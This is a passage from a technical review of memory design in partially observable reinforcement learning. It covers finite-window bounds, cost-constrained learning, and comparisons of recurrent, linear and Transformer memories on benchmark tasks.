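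With *γ* = 0.9, the bound is 200 × (1 − *κ*)^*l*, and no policy can have a total cost above 10. The table shows the shortest window that brings the bound to 0.1 or below, and the number of possible full-length windows with five observations and four actions.

| Rate of forgetting, *κ* | Window length needed | Possible windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 11 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 | 73 | about 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

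The required length grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. At *κ* = 0.5, one more step halves the error but multiplies the number of windows by 20. A longer horizon also requires a longer window. With *γ* = 0.99, the same target takes 18 steps at *κ* = 0.5 and 116 at *κ* = 0.1. Anjarlekar and colleagues derived a tighter bound for reward, but it gives the same three window lengths as the table because the two formulas differ noticeably only when both errors are large.

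### Why the cost limit has to come down

When an agent only maximises reward, the window's error reduces its reward. With a cost limit, the error also changes which policies count as safe. A policy that meets the limit in the window model may exceed it in reality by up to *δ*(*l*), and a policy that is safe in reality may look unsafe in the model. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore lower the limit inside the model from *d* to *d* − *δ*(*l*), so that every policy that meets the lower limit in the model also meets the original limit in reality.

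Some policy must still meet the lower limit. The slack is the distance between the original limit and the true cost of the safest available policy. Tightening the limit reduces the slack by *δ*(*l*), and the model may overstate the safest policy's cost by another *δ*(*l*), so the slack has to exceed 2*δ*(*l*). Suppose the limit is 1.0 and the safest policy costs 0.7. If *δ*(*l*) is 0.1, the tightened limit is 0.9 and the policy appears to cost at most 0.8, so it meets the limit. If *δ*(*l*) is 0.2, the tightened limit is 0.8 and the policy may appear to cost 0.9. The method may then find no acceptable policy, even though one exists.

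Thin slack also weakens the guarantee on reward. For the best policy under the tightened limit, their results combine to bound the lost reward by

$$2\delta(l)+\frac{2\delta(l)}{(1-\gamma)\,(\text{slack}-2\delta(l))}.$$

With a slack of 0.3 and *δ*(*l*) = 0.1, this bound comes to about 20, twice the most reward that any policy could earn, so an error small enough for the cost can still leave no guarantee on the reward. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 18 steps of memory instead of 11 at *κ* = 0.5, and 113 instead of 73 at *κ* = 0.1.

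### Learning the policy, and a test on a grid

The learning algorithm weights cost by a Lagrange multiplier and alternates between two updates. It first shifts the action probabilities in each window towards actions with a high estimated value, where value is reward minus the multiplier times cost. It then raises the multiplier if the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The estimates come from runs in the real environment.

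After *K* rounds, the average loss of reward and the average excess cost are each bounded by three terms: the window error, the error in the estimated values, and a term that shrinks as 1/√*K*. According to Zaccaria and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of its kind to cover both reward and cost for an agent that learns without a model.

The guarantee holds on average over the rounds. If the policy is 0.5 over the limit in half the rounds and 0.5 under it in the other half, the average excess is zero, but the last policy may be unsafe. To get the average behaviour in deployment, an operator has to draw one of the *K* policies at random at the start of each episode, as Zaccaria and colleagues do in their evaluation. The algorithm also stores a separate entry for every window and action, which rules out long windows and rich observations such as camera images.

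They tested it on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent starts at the middle of the left edge, earns reward at a goal on the opposite side, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. It sees one of five labels (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal) instead of its position. The label is random 10% of the time, and a random move replaces the agent's chosen one 30% of the time. The cost limit was 0.692, which they did not tighten in the main runs because they did not know *κ*. The table shows the results after 10,000 rounds, with values computed exactly in the window model.

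| Window length | Full-length windows | Average reward | Average cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.33 | 0.93 |

Longer windows improved both columns. A planner with the exact model and the full belief earned 3.43 at a cost of 0.68, within the limit. The agent with the longest window came within 3% of that reward but exceeded the cost limit by 34%. Some of the excess comes from the early rounds, which the average includes, because the penalty on cost starts at zero. An agent that could see its position would earn 4.16 at the limit, so most of the gap between that reward and the best window agent's comes from the position being hidden.

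The theory does not explain these numbers. Even if *κ* were 0.5, the bound for a window of four would be 12.5, above the largest possible cost. No positive *κ* fits this grid, because the agent can never leave the goal. An agent that has seen "goal" many times is almost certain it is there, and one more step brings its belief no closer to that of an agent still at the start.

Zaccaria and colleagues also tightened the limit by hand. With a window of three, the slack in the model was about 0.475. As they lowered the limit in steps from 0.692 to 0.336, both the true cost and the reward fell. An operator who does not know *κ* can also set the margin by measuring the true cost in trials. At 1,000 rounds, the step sizes that the theorem prescribes made the policy updates about 380 to 3,000 times smaller than in the main runs, depending on the window length. With these smaller updates, the excess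 cost fell further but the reward improved much more slowly.

### What the bound implies in practice

The bound is an upper limit on the error, so an agent with *κ* = 0.1 may need fewer than 73 steps. It covers every policy and every history, including histories that almost never occur. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an extreme example. In its test environment, Probe, a hidden state switches between two values with probability 5% per step. The agent can use a step to probe, which usually reveals the state, or act on what it believes and gain or lose a point.

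They prove that the filter is stable when every state can follow every other and every observation can occur in every state. Probe meets both conditions, but the formula gives a rate of only 0.0025. For a modelling error of 0.1, their theorem therefore requires a window of about 1,200 steps and more than 10⁴⁹⁸⁰ steps of data. But in simulation, windows of one to five steps worked well, and with enough data the algorithm approached the best value available for each window length. The best policy probes once, acts on the result for a few steps and probes again.

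The formula is pessimistic because it gives a lower rate when an observation is rare in some state, as happens when the probe is accurate. By the argument used for the switching machine, the influence of the past in Probe fades at least as fast as 0.9^*l*, so *κ* is 0.1, 40 times the formula's rate. The derivation's conclusion is also too strong, because the switching machine has both properties but violates the step-by-step condition. The properties therefore guarantee only the weaker form of the condition for shared windows.

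The bound is still useful for design. Under the bound, the required length grows roughly in proportion to 1/*κ*, so an environment that forgets ten times more slowly needs a window about ten times longer for the same guarantee. The bound also gives the quantity to compare with the slack.

An operator can measure whether a shorter window is good enough. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) trained agents that could use their whole history, then evaluated each one while rebuilding its memory from only the last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 observations. On a pole-balancing task that was almost fully visible, the reward reached its plateau with very short windows. When they hid part of the state, the reward recovered only with longer windows. They also computed how far back an agent looks on average, from how strongly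 its output responds to small changes in earlier inputs. On tasks where the agent had to repeat what it saw *k* steps ago, this measure grew with *k*.

These tests measured reward, and an alarm that matters in one episode out of a hundred barely changes the average. A safety version of the test should record the safety cost and include episodes where the warning came early. Even on the nearly fully observable task, cutting the memory to a single observation hurt agents trained with full histories, probably because they had never seen such short ones. A poor score may therefore overstate how much memory the task needs, and retraining with the shorter window is a fairer test.

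### What a longer window costs in data

Longer windows also take more data to learn from. Without any assumption about the environment, the number of trials can grow exponentially, and a guarantee that a short memory is enough only partly solves this problem. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) studies environments in which the last *m* steps always identify the hidden state exactly, a property called decodability. Even there, an agent may need on the order of *A*^*m*/*ε*² trials to come within *ε* of the best reward, where *A* is the number of actions. With four actions, *m* = 11 and *ε* = 0.1, that is about 400 million trials. The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock, where the agent learns nothing about the reward until it has tried a whole sequence of *m* actions.

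An environment can have filter stability without being decodable. In the switching machine, the influence of old readings fades, but no number of noisy readings identifies the state for certain. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested decodability on three simulated walking tasks by trying to predict the hidden state from recent observations. Errors persisted, especially in the first steps of an episode. This suggests that exact decodability is too strong an assumption for these tasks, though imperfect training could also explain the errors. They also report that the exponential complexity in decodable environments disappears if the agent can see the hidden state during training.

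The results for filter stability have improved quickly. Kara and Yüksel first assumed a known model, and with the constants they derive, their main theorem covers only discount factors below 0.2. The later bounds hold for every discount factor below 1. Kara and Yüksel later proved that an agent can eventually learn a window policy without a model, but they did not bound how long this takes. Anjarlekar and colleagues then bounded the error after a finite amount of data for a standard learning rule, in which the agent updates its estimate for one window from the reward just received and its estimate for the next window. It was not obvious that this rule would work, because in the real environment the next observation depends on the whole history, not just the window.

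Jordan and Kamgarpour instead count how often one window follows another, then plan in the resulting model. For a fixed window length, halving the error takes about four times as much data with their method, while the guarantees for earlier methods imply sixteen times. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the window length, and in Probe each extra step multiplies it by more than 14,000.

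Zaccaria and colleagues estimate that their constrained version needs data in proportion to 1/*ε*⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where *ε* is the error beyond what the window causes. More data cannot reduce the error from the window itself. The estimate assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every window often enough, which they have not proved for their algorithm.

### When no window is long enough

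Some observations stay relevant no matter how long ago they were made. Suppose the machine never changes again, and the agent reads the sensor once and then walks down a corridor where it sees nothing and can only move forward. With a risk limit of 10%, it may cross at the end if the reading was quiet, because the risk is 9.7%, but not if the reading was an alarm, because the risk is then 63%. Once the corridor is longer than the window, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. If it falls back on the original 30% risk, it never crosses, even after a quiet reading, and if it crosses anyway, it also does so after an alarm. The 53-point gap between the two risks doesn't shrink as the agent walks, so no positive *κ* satisfies the condition. A window of 20 would be enough if the corridor always had 20 steps, but no window is long enough if the corridor can be any length.

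If the agent can choose how to walk, it could get around this by keeping to the left wall after an alarm and to the right wall after a quiet reading, so that its recent moves record which reading it received. Planning with the window model would not lead to this solution, because the model restarts each belief from the initial probabilities and so treats the choice of wall as carrying no information about the earlier reading.

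If the agent reads the sensor of this unchanging machine at every step, a window fails only in rare cases. After 15 alarms and then ten quiet readings, the full history gives a 99.8% risk, while a window of the last ten readings gives practically zero. The worst-case condition therefore fails at every window length. But a live machine produces ten quiet readings in a row only about once in ten million tries, so a window of ten is very accurate on average. Kara and Yüksel work with such averages because requiring beliefs to converge for every sequence of observations, however unlikely, is usually too strict. They distinguish two reasons why a filter forgets: the environment mixes its states, as the switching machine does, or the observations are informative enough to correct any earlier mistake. Arguments of the second kind usually show that the error eventually disappears but not how fast,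 so they do not give a window length.

The hospital robot's visit to the ward also stays relevant no matter how long ago it happened. The robot can separately store which stage of the rule it has reached, and keep a short window of recent observations for information that becomes outdated, such as its estimate of where people are.

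## Choosing a memory: windows, recurrent networks and Transformers

Storing the rule's stage separately works for the hospital robot because its designer knew which fact mattered. When the designer doesn't know in advance which observations will matter, the agent has to learn what to keep, and the design of its memory limits what it can learn.

| Memory | What it keeps | How it forgets | Cost of one decision |
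|---|---|---|---|
| Window | The last few steps, exactly | Drops each step at a fixed age | Constant |
| Gated recurrent network | A vector of fixed size | Overwrites entries, depending on what it observes | Constant |
| Linear recurrent network | A vector of running sums | Lets entries fade at set rates | Constant |
| Attention over the full history | Every step | Never, though it may give a step little weight | Grows with every step |

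### How each memory works

In the formulas below, *m* is the memory after step *t* and *o* is the latest observation. A window adds the newest action and observation at each step and drops the oldest pair:

$$m_t=(o_{t-l},a_{t-l},\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Four stacked frames are enough to show how objects move in an Atari game. Long gaps between seeing something and needing it are harder to handle, as *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) shows with the T-maze. In this standard test, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and, at the far end, must turn the way the cue indicated. For a corridor of length *L*, the window must hold *L* + 2 observations, although only the cue and the junction matter.

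A recurrent network computes a new memory vector at every step from the old one and the latest observation. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, does this in two stages:

$$\tilde m_t=\tanh\big(Wo_t+U(\rho_t\odot m_{t-1})+e\big),\qquad m_t=(1-g_t)\odot m_{t-1}+g_t\odot\tilde m_t$$

The first stage proposes new content. *W*, *U* and *e* are learned weights, the reset gate *ρ* sets how much of the old memory enters the proposal, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second stage mixes the proposal into the old memory, with the update gate *g* setting the fraction of each entry to replace, between 0 and 1. Both gates depend on the observation and the old memory, so a trained network can keep a value in the corridors and replace it at the disinfection station. Even small updates add up, and if *g* stays at 2%, only 36% of the original value is left after 50 steps. The long short-term memory, or LSTM,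 is an older design with three gates, including separate ones for how much to forget and how much to add.

A recurrent network's fixed-size memory is mainly an advantage after training. To teach the network what to keep, the usual method stores whole sequences and traces later errors back through every step, so longer sequences need more storage and computation.

Part of a recurrent network's ability to remember needs no training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents a recurrent network with random weights, froze it, and trained only the layers around it. These agents recalled information over hundreds of steps and did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with 47% to 70% fewer trainable parameters. Wang, He and Jin also mention an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting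 tasks. A frozen network may therefore be a poor choice for the agent at the door, which has to count alarms and quiet readings.

A Transformer stores two vectors for every past step, a key and a value. At each decision it computes a query *q* from the current step, compares it with every key *k*, and returns a weighted average of the values *v*:

$$m_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt n)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt n)}$$

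Here *n* is the length of the key vectors. Steps whose keys match the query get most of the weight, so an alarm from 500 steps ago can be as easy to retrieve as one from five steps ago. Because the result is an average, one quiet reading and two quiet readings give the same result, although the risk at the door is 9.7% after one and 2.6% after two. The network also needs the number of readings, which it can get from the position code that Transformers usually add to each step.

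A linear recurrent network drops the gates and updates its memory by

$$m_t=A\,m_{t-1}+\phi(o_t)$$

where *φ* is a learned function of the observation and the matrix *A* sets how quickly each part of the memory fades. Because the old memory enters only through a multiplication, a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, which makes training much faster. In some newer versions, *A* also depends on the latest input.

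### An alarm followed by a quiet reading

A linear memory with a single number is enough for the unchanging machine at the door. The number is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the risk that the machine is live. It starts at −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of 30%. Each alarm adds 1.39, the natural logarithm of four, and each quiet reading subtracts 1.39, so Bayes' rule becomes a running sum with *A* = 1.

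| Memory | At the start | After the alarm | After the quiet reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window that holds one reading | 30% | 63% | 9.7% |
| Sum of log-odds | −0.85 (30%) | 0.54 (63%) | −0.85 (30%) |

Like the earlier count of quiet readings minus alarms, the sum keeps the alarm's effect without a separate record of it.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this to environments in which each state leads to exactly one next state. They prove that a linear memory with one number per state can reproduce the logarithm of the belief exactly, apart from a constant that is the same for every state. If a robot always moves one square when told to, the matrix *A* moves each number to the next square's slot, and the memory then adds the evidence from the latest observation. When the next state is random,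 the exact update contains the logarithm of a sum, which a linear rule cannot reproduce in general.

They tested this idea on RingWorld, a small game with 12 positions on a ring. The agent observes only which of four beacons is strongest. Three positions are traps that carry a penalty, two are goals, and each move has a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping. Over eight training runs, agents with the exact belief did best, and a linear memory built from the known rules of the game came close. A learned version of that memory used only 12 numbers. A general-purpose linear memory learned from scratch needed 256 to match it, and both did worse than the memory built from the rules.

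The form of the memory also mattered, even when it held the right information. When the policy received the exact filter's logarithms directly, it learned slowly and erratically, because these numbers became more and more negative as the episode went on. Converting them to probabilities fixed the problem.

### From stacked frames to Transformers

The early deep Q-network, which played Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action, took a stack of four frames as input. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) replaced the stack with an LSTM that received one frame at a time. The resulting agent, DRQN, matched the original's performance and was more robust to missing information, according to Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp's *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026).

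Transformers took longer to work in reinforcement learning. According to *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the standard design was too unstable to train and often failed to learn anything. The paper's variant, GTrXL, changes where the network rescales its signals, so that the agent starts out reacting mostly to the current observation and learns to use memory later. It also uses a gate to combine each layer's input and output. GTrXL outperformed LSTMs on three groups of tasks, two of which test memory.

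*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) showed how much comparisons with recurrent agents depend on tuning. Earlier work had found that plain recurrent agents performed worse than methods specialised for particular kinds of POMDP. With carefully chosen architecture and settings, a recurrent agent learned faster and reached a higher final reward than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

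Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, applied attention to a window of the last 50 observations, so their agent could not use anything older. Over five runs per task, it learned faster than DRQN and ended with better results on nearly all tasks, while an agent without memory never got above 50% success. The training method mattered as much as the architecture. In a card-matching game, the agent succeeded about 90% of the time when it learned from its estimates at every step of the window, and 9% when it learned only from the estimate at the last step.

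They also plotted the attention weights in a grid world where a coloured beacon tells the agent which flag to reach. The agent gave the beacon a large weight at every later step. An engineer can therefore check whether a warning still receives attention, which is much harder with a recurrent network's memory vector. But researchers disagree about how well such weights explain a network's decisions.

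### Benchmarks built to test memory

A higher score on a partially observable task does not always come from better memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, hid part of the state from simulated robots. On several tasks, recurrent agents with partial observations beat memoryless agents that could see the full state, so the memoryless agents' lower scores had some cause other than missing information. Changing the network size or the number of parallel simulations also changed the results.

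POBAX, a benchmark by Tao and colleagues, includes only tasks where an agent that receives more of the hidden information clearly outperforms one that receives only the current observation, with other settings roughly equal. In one task, Battleship, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit and has to remember where it has already fired. They tested a recurrent agent, a recurrent agent with an extra training signal for memory, and a Transformer across 30 runs per task. All three scored above the agents without memory and below the agents with more information, so there is room for better memories. The benchmark leaves out one maze because it was too hard for all three.

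Bhethanabhotla and colleagues used seven POBAX tasks to test memories made of complex numbers. Their starting point is that repeated multiplication distorts a memory. After 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of a value, and a factor of 1.1 makes it more than 100 times larger. A unitary matrix *U* avoids both, because it rotates a vector of complex numbers without changing its length. Their memory follows

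$$m_t=\sigma(U m_{t-1}+V x_t)$$

where *x* is the encoded observation, *V* is a learned matrix and *σ* changes the size of each entry but not its angle. They replaced the GRU in a standard agent with this memory and ran each task five times.

The clearest gain was on RockSample, where a rover checks rocks with a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. Like the agent at the door, the rover has to combine several noisy readings. On the smaller of two grids, the best complex-valued memory earned roughly twice the GRU's reward. The methods performed similarly on a 75-step T-maze, Battleship and one of the two walking tasks. The gain on Craftax, a survival game, was larger, but the experiments could not reproduce POBAX's published results for that game, so the comparison is weak. Most of the new memories were also tuned, while the GRU kept its published training settings, so tuning may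 explain part of the gain on RockSample.

None of these benchmarks has a cost limit, so they show only which memories help an agent earn reward.

### Hazards that come and go

An agent that remembers an old fact for too long can be as dangerous as one that forgets it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) test this with an "Endless T-Maze", a chain of corridors in which each new cue cancels the previous one. They trained each agent ten times and tested every trained agent on 100 episodes. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent took every turn correctly.

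| Task | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful Memory | Stable Hadamard Memory | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor of length 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten corridors of length 5 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% | 0% |
| Ten corridors of random length up to 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fast and Forgetful Memory lets old content fade at fixed rates. This was enough when every corridor had the same length, but it failed when the lengths varied. The LSTM's forget gate can respond to the new cue whenever it appears. A recurrent network without gates worked in only a few settings. A GRU did better, and the LSTM adapted best to corridors of a new length.

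GTrXL's results are limited evidence about attention. It scored only 50% on a single corridor, the same as guessing, so it had not learned to hold even one cue. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that rewards were too rare for it to learn from, which would be a problem of training rather than storage. GTrXL solved an easy task with coloured cubes, where rewards were more frequent and the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time.

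In the harder versions of the cube task, three cubes jump to new places at random, and the agent has to update what it knows about one cube while keeping what it knows about the others. All five designs scored zero. A robot that tracks several people or vehicles has the same kind of problem, and this experiment gives no reason to prefer any of the designs for it.

Outdated evidence can lead an agent to treat a dangerous crossing as safe. In the example of the machine at the door, suppose the agent adds up log-odds as if the machine never changed, and has seen 20 quiet readings in a row. It treats the crossing as safe as long as quiet readings outnumber alarms by at least two. If the machine now goes live and stays live, the lead of 20 shrinks by 0.6 per reading on average, so the agent takes about 32 readings to stop treating the crossing as safe.

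The remedy is to discount old evidence. Zhao and colleagues do this with a filter for environments that follow a fixed pattern except for occasional random jumps:

$$m_t=(1-\delta)\,A\,m_{t-1}+\delta\,\log p(o_t\mid \text{state})$$

The last term contains, for each state, the logarithm of the probability of the latest observation. A larger *δ* makes the memory react faster but also more sensitive to noise. They prove that, with a suitable *δ*, the filter's long-run error rate in guessing the state goes to zero as quickly as the exact belief's when jumps become rarer.

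Suppose the machine switches with probability 5% per step, and a long run of quiet readings is followed by a run of alarms. The exact belief that the machine is live rises above 50% at the second alarm. With *δ* = 0.3, the filter's guess also changes to "live" at the second alarm, but with *δ* = 0.1 it takes seven alarms. However, with *δ* = 0.3, two false alarms in a row can also change the guess.

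The guarantee covers only which state is most likely, but the 5% rule requires a probability. The filter averages its evidence, so its log-odds at this door always stay between −1.39 and 1.39. The implied risk therefore stays between 20% and 80%, even after a long run of quiet readings has brought the true risk down to 1.7%. An agent that treated the filter's output as a probability would never cross. A policy trained on that output would have to learn its own threshold.

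Discounting also shows when memory stops being useful. If the machine switched with probability 50% at every step, earlier readings would give no information about its current condition, so the latest reading would be as useful as the whole history.

### Measuring how far back an agent looks

The size of a memory does not show how much of the past an agent uses. Temporal Range, the measure of average look-back that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose, is

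$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where *T* is the last step of the recorded sequence and *w* measures how strongly the agent's later outputs respond to a small change in the observation at step *t*.

Different networks can solve the same task with very different ranges. On the almost fully visible pole-balancing task, four recurrent networks all balanced the pole well, but the GRU had a range of about 2 steps, while the LSTM and the two other designs had ranges of 10 to 12. In a task where agents had to repeat the first thing they saw, the LSTM earned a perfect score with a range of 12.5, and the GRU earned 0.36 with a range of 3.7. A short range suggests a problem when the task needs old information, but a long range on an easy task may only mean the network is inefficient.

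The absolute numbers need careful interpretation. On a task where agents should repeat the observation from one step ago, the measured range was between 8 and 12 instead of 1. Part of the error comes from the formula used in the experiments, which averages an observation's influence over all later outputs but counts its age from the end of the sequence instead of from the output it affected. For a perfect agent on a 64-step sequence of this task, the formula gives about 13, whereas using only the last output's response would give exactly 1.

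The measure can still help in choosing a window. On the task of repeating the observation from ten steps ago, its range of 16.6 suggested a window of 18, and a large network restricted to that window scored 0.98 out of 1. With a window of nine, too short to contain the right observation, the score fell to 0.05. The same network scored 0.56 with its usual uninterrupted memory. Rebuilding the memory at each step evidently helped, so the test does not cleanly show how much of the network's usual memory the window preserved.

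The average can hide the past observation that matters most for safety. If 95% of an agent's sensitivity is to the previous observation and 5% is to an alarm 40 steps ago, the average is just under 3 steps, so an engineer should look at the weight of each past step. It also helps to change an early reading from "alarm" to "quiet" and see whether the action changes, because the response to a tiny change in an input doesn't always predict the response to a full reversal.

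### Matching the memory to the task

A window is a good choice when the gap between a warning and the decision is short and has a known maximum. Its contents are easy to inspect, and an old error disappears when it leaves the window.

When a few unchanging facts matter for a long time, most of a long window is wasted. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead give the agent a few memory slots and let it learn which observation to discard at each step. In the T-maze, two slots were enough for an agent trained on corridors of length 16 to handle corridors of up to a million steps.

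This saving can make the agent's estimates less accurate. In a corridor of length 3, an agent that keeps only the cue and its current view doesn't know how far along it is. It still turns the right way, but at the start of the grey stretch it predicts the average discounted reward over the three places it could be. With a discount factor of 0.9, it predicts 0.81 when the true value is 0.73. A prediction of future cost from the same memory could be wrong in the same way, so a memory that is good enough for choosing actions may be too poor for estimating risk.

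Gated recurrent networks have the best evidence for remembering facts that change at unpredictable times, at least when each new cue replaces a single old one. A linear recurrent network is attractive when the environment is nearly deterministic and training has to be fast, but memory that fades at a fixed rate suits irregular changes less well. Newer linear designs whose fading depends on the input might close this gap, but the Endless T-Maze experiments did not test them.

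Attention over the full history suits tasks of limited length in which the agent may need to recover the exact details of any past step. Its memory use matters once the agent runs for long periods. In the tests in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a small Transformer stored about 6 KB per step, or about 5 GB after a day of ten decisions per second. The paper's design stays at 250 KB, about what the full history takes up after 40 steps. It keeps up to 32 recent steps exactly and a short summary of everything earlier. Once it has stored 32 steps, the network combines them with the old summary into a new one, then clears them.

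After training on tasks of 500 steps, agents ran two of the tasks for 4,000 steps without further training. Agents with the summary maintained their performance and finished ahead of all the alternatives, including a GRU, a 40-step window and attention over the full history. They also adapted better than the GRU and full attention when the hidden layout changed. Giving an agent the summary from a different task shifted its behaviour towards that task, which shows that its decisions depended on the summary. Replacing the summary at each rewrite was more stable than adding to it.

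The long runs tested information that the agent could find again, such as the location of a key. A warning that appears only once has to survive every rewrite of the memory, about 125 in 4,000 steps compared with about 15 in a training task. The test with a one-time cue used a corridor of only 128 cells. If the designer can say in advance what such a warning looks like, it is safer to keep it in a separate record that the network cannot overwrite, like the stage of the hospital robot's rule.

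## Training the memory with limited data

A network that learns what to remember usually needs more experience the longer its memory has to be, partly because the number of possible histories grows and partly because its input gets larger. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) trained recurrent agents on grid worlds in which each step supplies 147 numbers for the observation and 7 for the action. A history of 60 steps therefore has 9,240 numbers, and the network has to find the few that matter.

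The learning signal also has to travel further, because a network learning to store an alarm must trace an error at the crossing back through every step in between. Like a stored memory, the signal can fade or grow out of control when every step multiplies it. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues found that gradients became undefined numbers, a common symptom of such growth, in about 30% of their LSTM runs on a task that required remembering information for 1,000 steps.

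Old information also affects the outcome in only a few episodes. Suppose the agent at the door takes two readings and crosses whenever the second is quiet. Ignoring the first reading does harm only if it was an alarm, the second was quiet and the machine is live, which happens in 48 of 1,000 episodes. If the machine were live 1% of the time instead of 30%, this would happen in fewer than two. An agent that already stays out in these cases never experiences the harm.

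### Remembering a fact and learning to look for it

Credit assignment means finding which past action caused an outcome. If the sensor at the door lights up by itself, the agent only has to remember the reading. If the agent has to press a button first, it must also learn that pressing was worthwhile, even though the press brings no immediate reward and the benefit comes only at the crossing.

Ni and colleagues (2023) define memory length as the number of recent steps that are as informative as the whole history, and credit assignment length as the number of steps before the total reward from the best action overtakes the total from any other. They built two versions of the T-maze to separate these lengths. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue where it starts. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the start, so the agent has to step back before it walks to the junction.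 A correct turn earns a reward of 1, falling behind schedule brings a small penalty, and an agent that guesses earns 0.5 on average.

| | Passive T-maze | Active T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Memory length | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Credit assignment length | 1 step | Whole episode |
| Transformer | Solves it at up to 1,500 steps | Fails at 250 steps |
| LSTM | Falters from 250 steps | Fails at 250 steps |

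*When Do Transformers Shine in RL? Decoupling Memory from Credit Assignment* concludes that Transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. In the active maze, Transformers still beat LSTMs at around 100 steps. Adding layers helped up to about that length, but four layers were no better than two, and none of the depths tested solved the longer mazes.

Poor exploration remains possible, although they rule it out because the agents reached the junction. Stepping back helps only once the agent can use the cue, and it can learn to use the cue only in episodes in which it stepped back. An agent that had learned neither to step back nor to use the cue would also reach the junction and guess.

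The Transformer's advantage in memory was smaller in a harder task, where agents saw images and had to recall a colour. Beyond 120 steps, Transformers did slightly better than LSTMs, but both were close to the one-third success rate of an agent without memory. Simulated robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities need only a short memory, and in most of them LSTMs learned from less experience than Transformers.

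Later experiments show that long recall does not require a Transformer. Wang and colleagues gave agents a one-bit cue at the first step and asked them to recall it at the end. A trained linear recurrent network recalled the cue perfectly after 512 steps, and a trained GRU did so after 128. With random, frozen recurrent weights, the linear network managed 256 steps and the GRU 128. The agent still has to learn to read the memory, though. When the researchers also froze the small layers that follow each recurrent unit, the average score on 18 tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the linear network and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU.

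Some researchers use "credit assignment" for a different problem, getting a learning signal to an old memory. According to *Memo* (2025), attention helps because it connects later steps directly to earlier memories. The paper's test is a passive T-maze of length 2,000, so the agent never has to decide whether to look for information. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) says that attention alone does not solve long-term credit assignment, and adds annotations that mark which past step a later decision depends on.

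*Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) gives a reason to qualify the negative result. It uses a Transformer as a world model, a learned simulator of the environment, and improves the actions by tracing gradients back through its predictions. On eight control tasks, only a Transformer conditioned on the actions stayed reliable as the horizon grew, while the other models struggled beyond 100 steps. Attention gives the gradient a short path from the outcome to each action. Conditioning the model on the intermediate states removed this advantage because the gradient then had to pass through all of them. The tasks are fully observable, so they do not test whether an agent learns to look for information.

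### How many steps to backpropagate through

The usual training method for recurrent networks, which traces errors back through every step, is called backpropagation through time. Because long episodes make it expensive, most implementations stop after *L* steps. In this truncated form, which *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the effect of the weights *w* on the memory *m* is approximately

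$$\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial w}\approx\sum_{k=t-L}^{t}\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{t}C_i\Big)B_k$$

Here *B* is the direct effect of the weights on the memory at step *k*, and *C* measures how strongly the memory at step *i* responds to the memory one step earlier. The exact sum would start at the first step of the episode.

Most software cuts episodes into segments of *L* steps. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* that the gradient across a segment boundary is zero. If the alarm is in one segment and the crossing in the next, no update teaches the network to store the alarm. The network may still keep a trace of it by chance, as the frozen networks did. Later layers can learn to use that trace, but only if training carries the memory over from one segment to the next.

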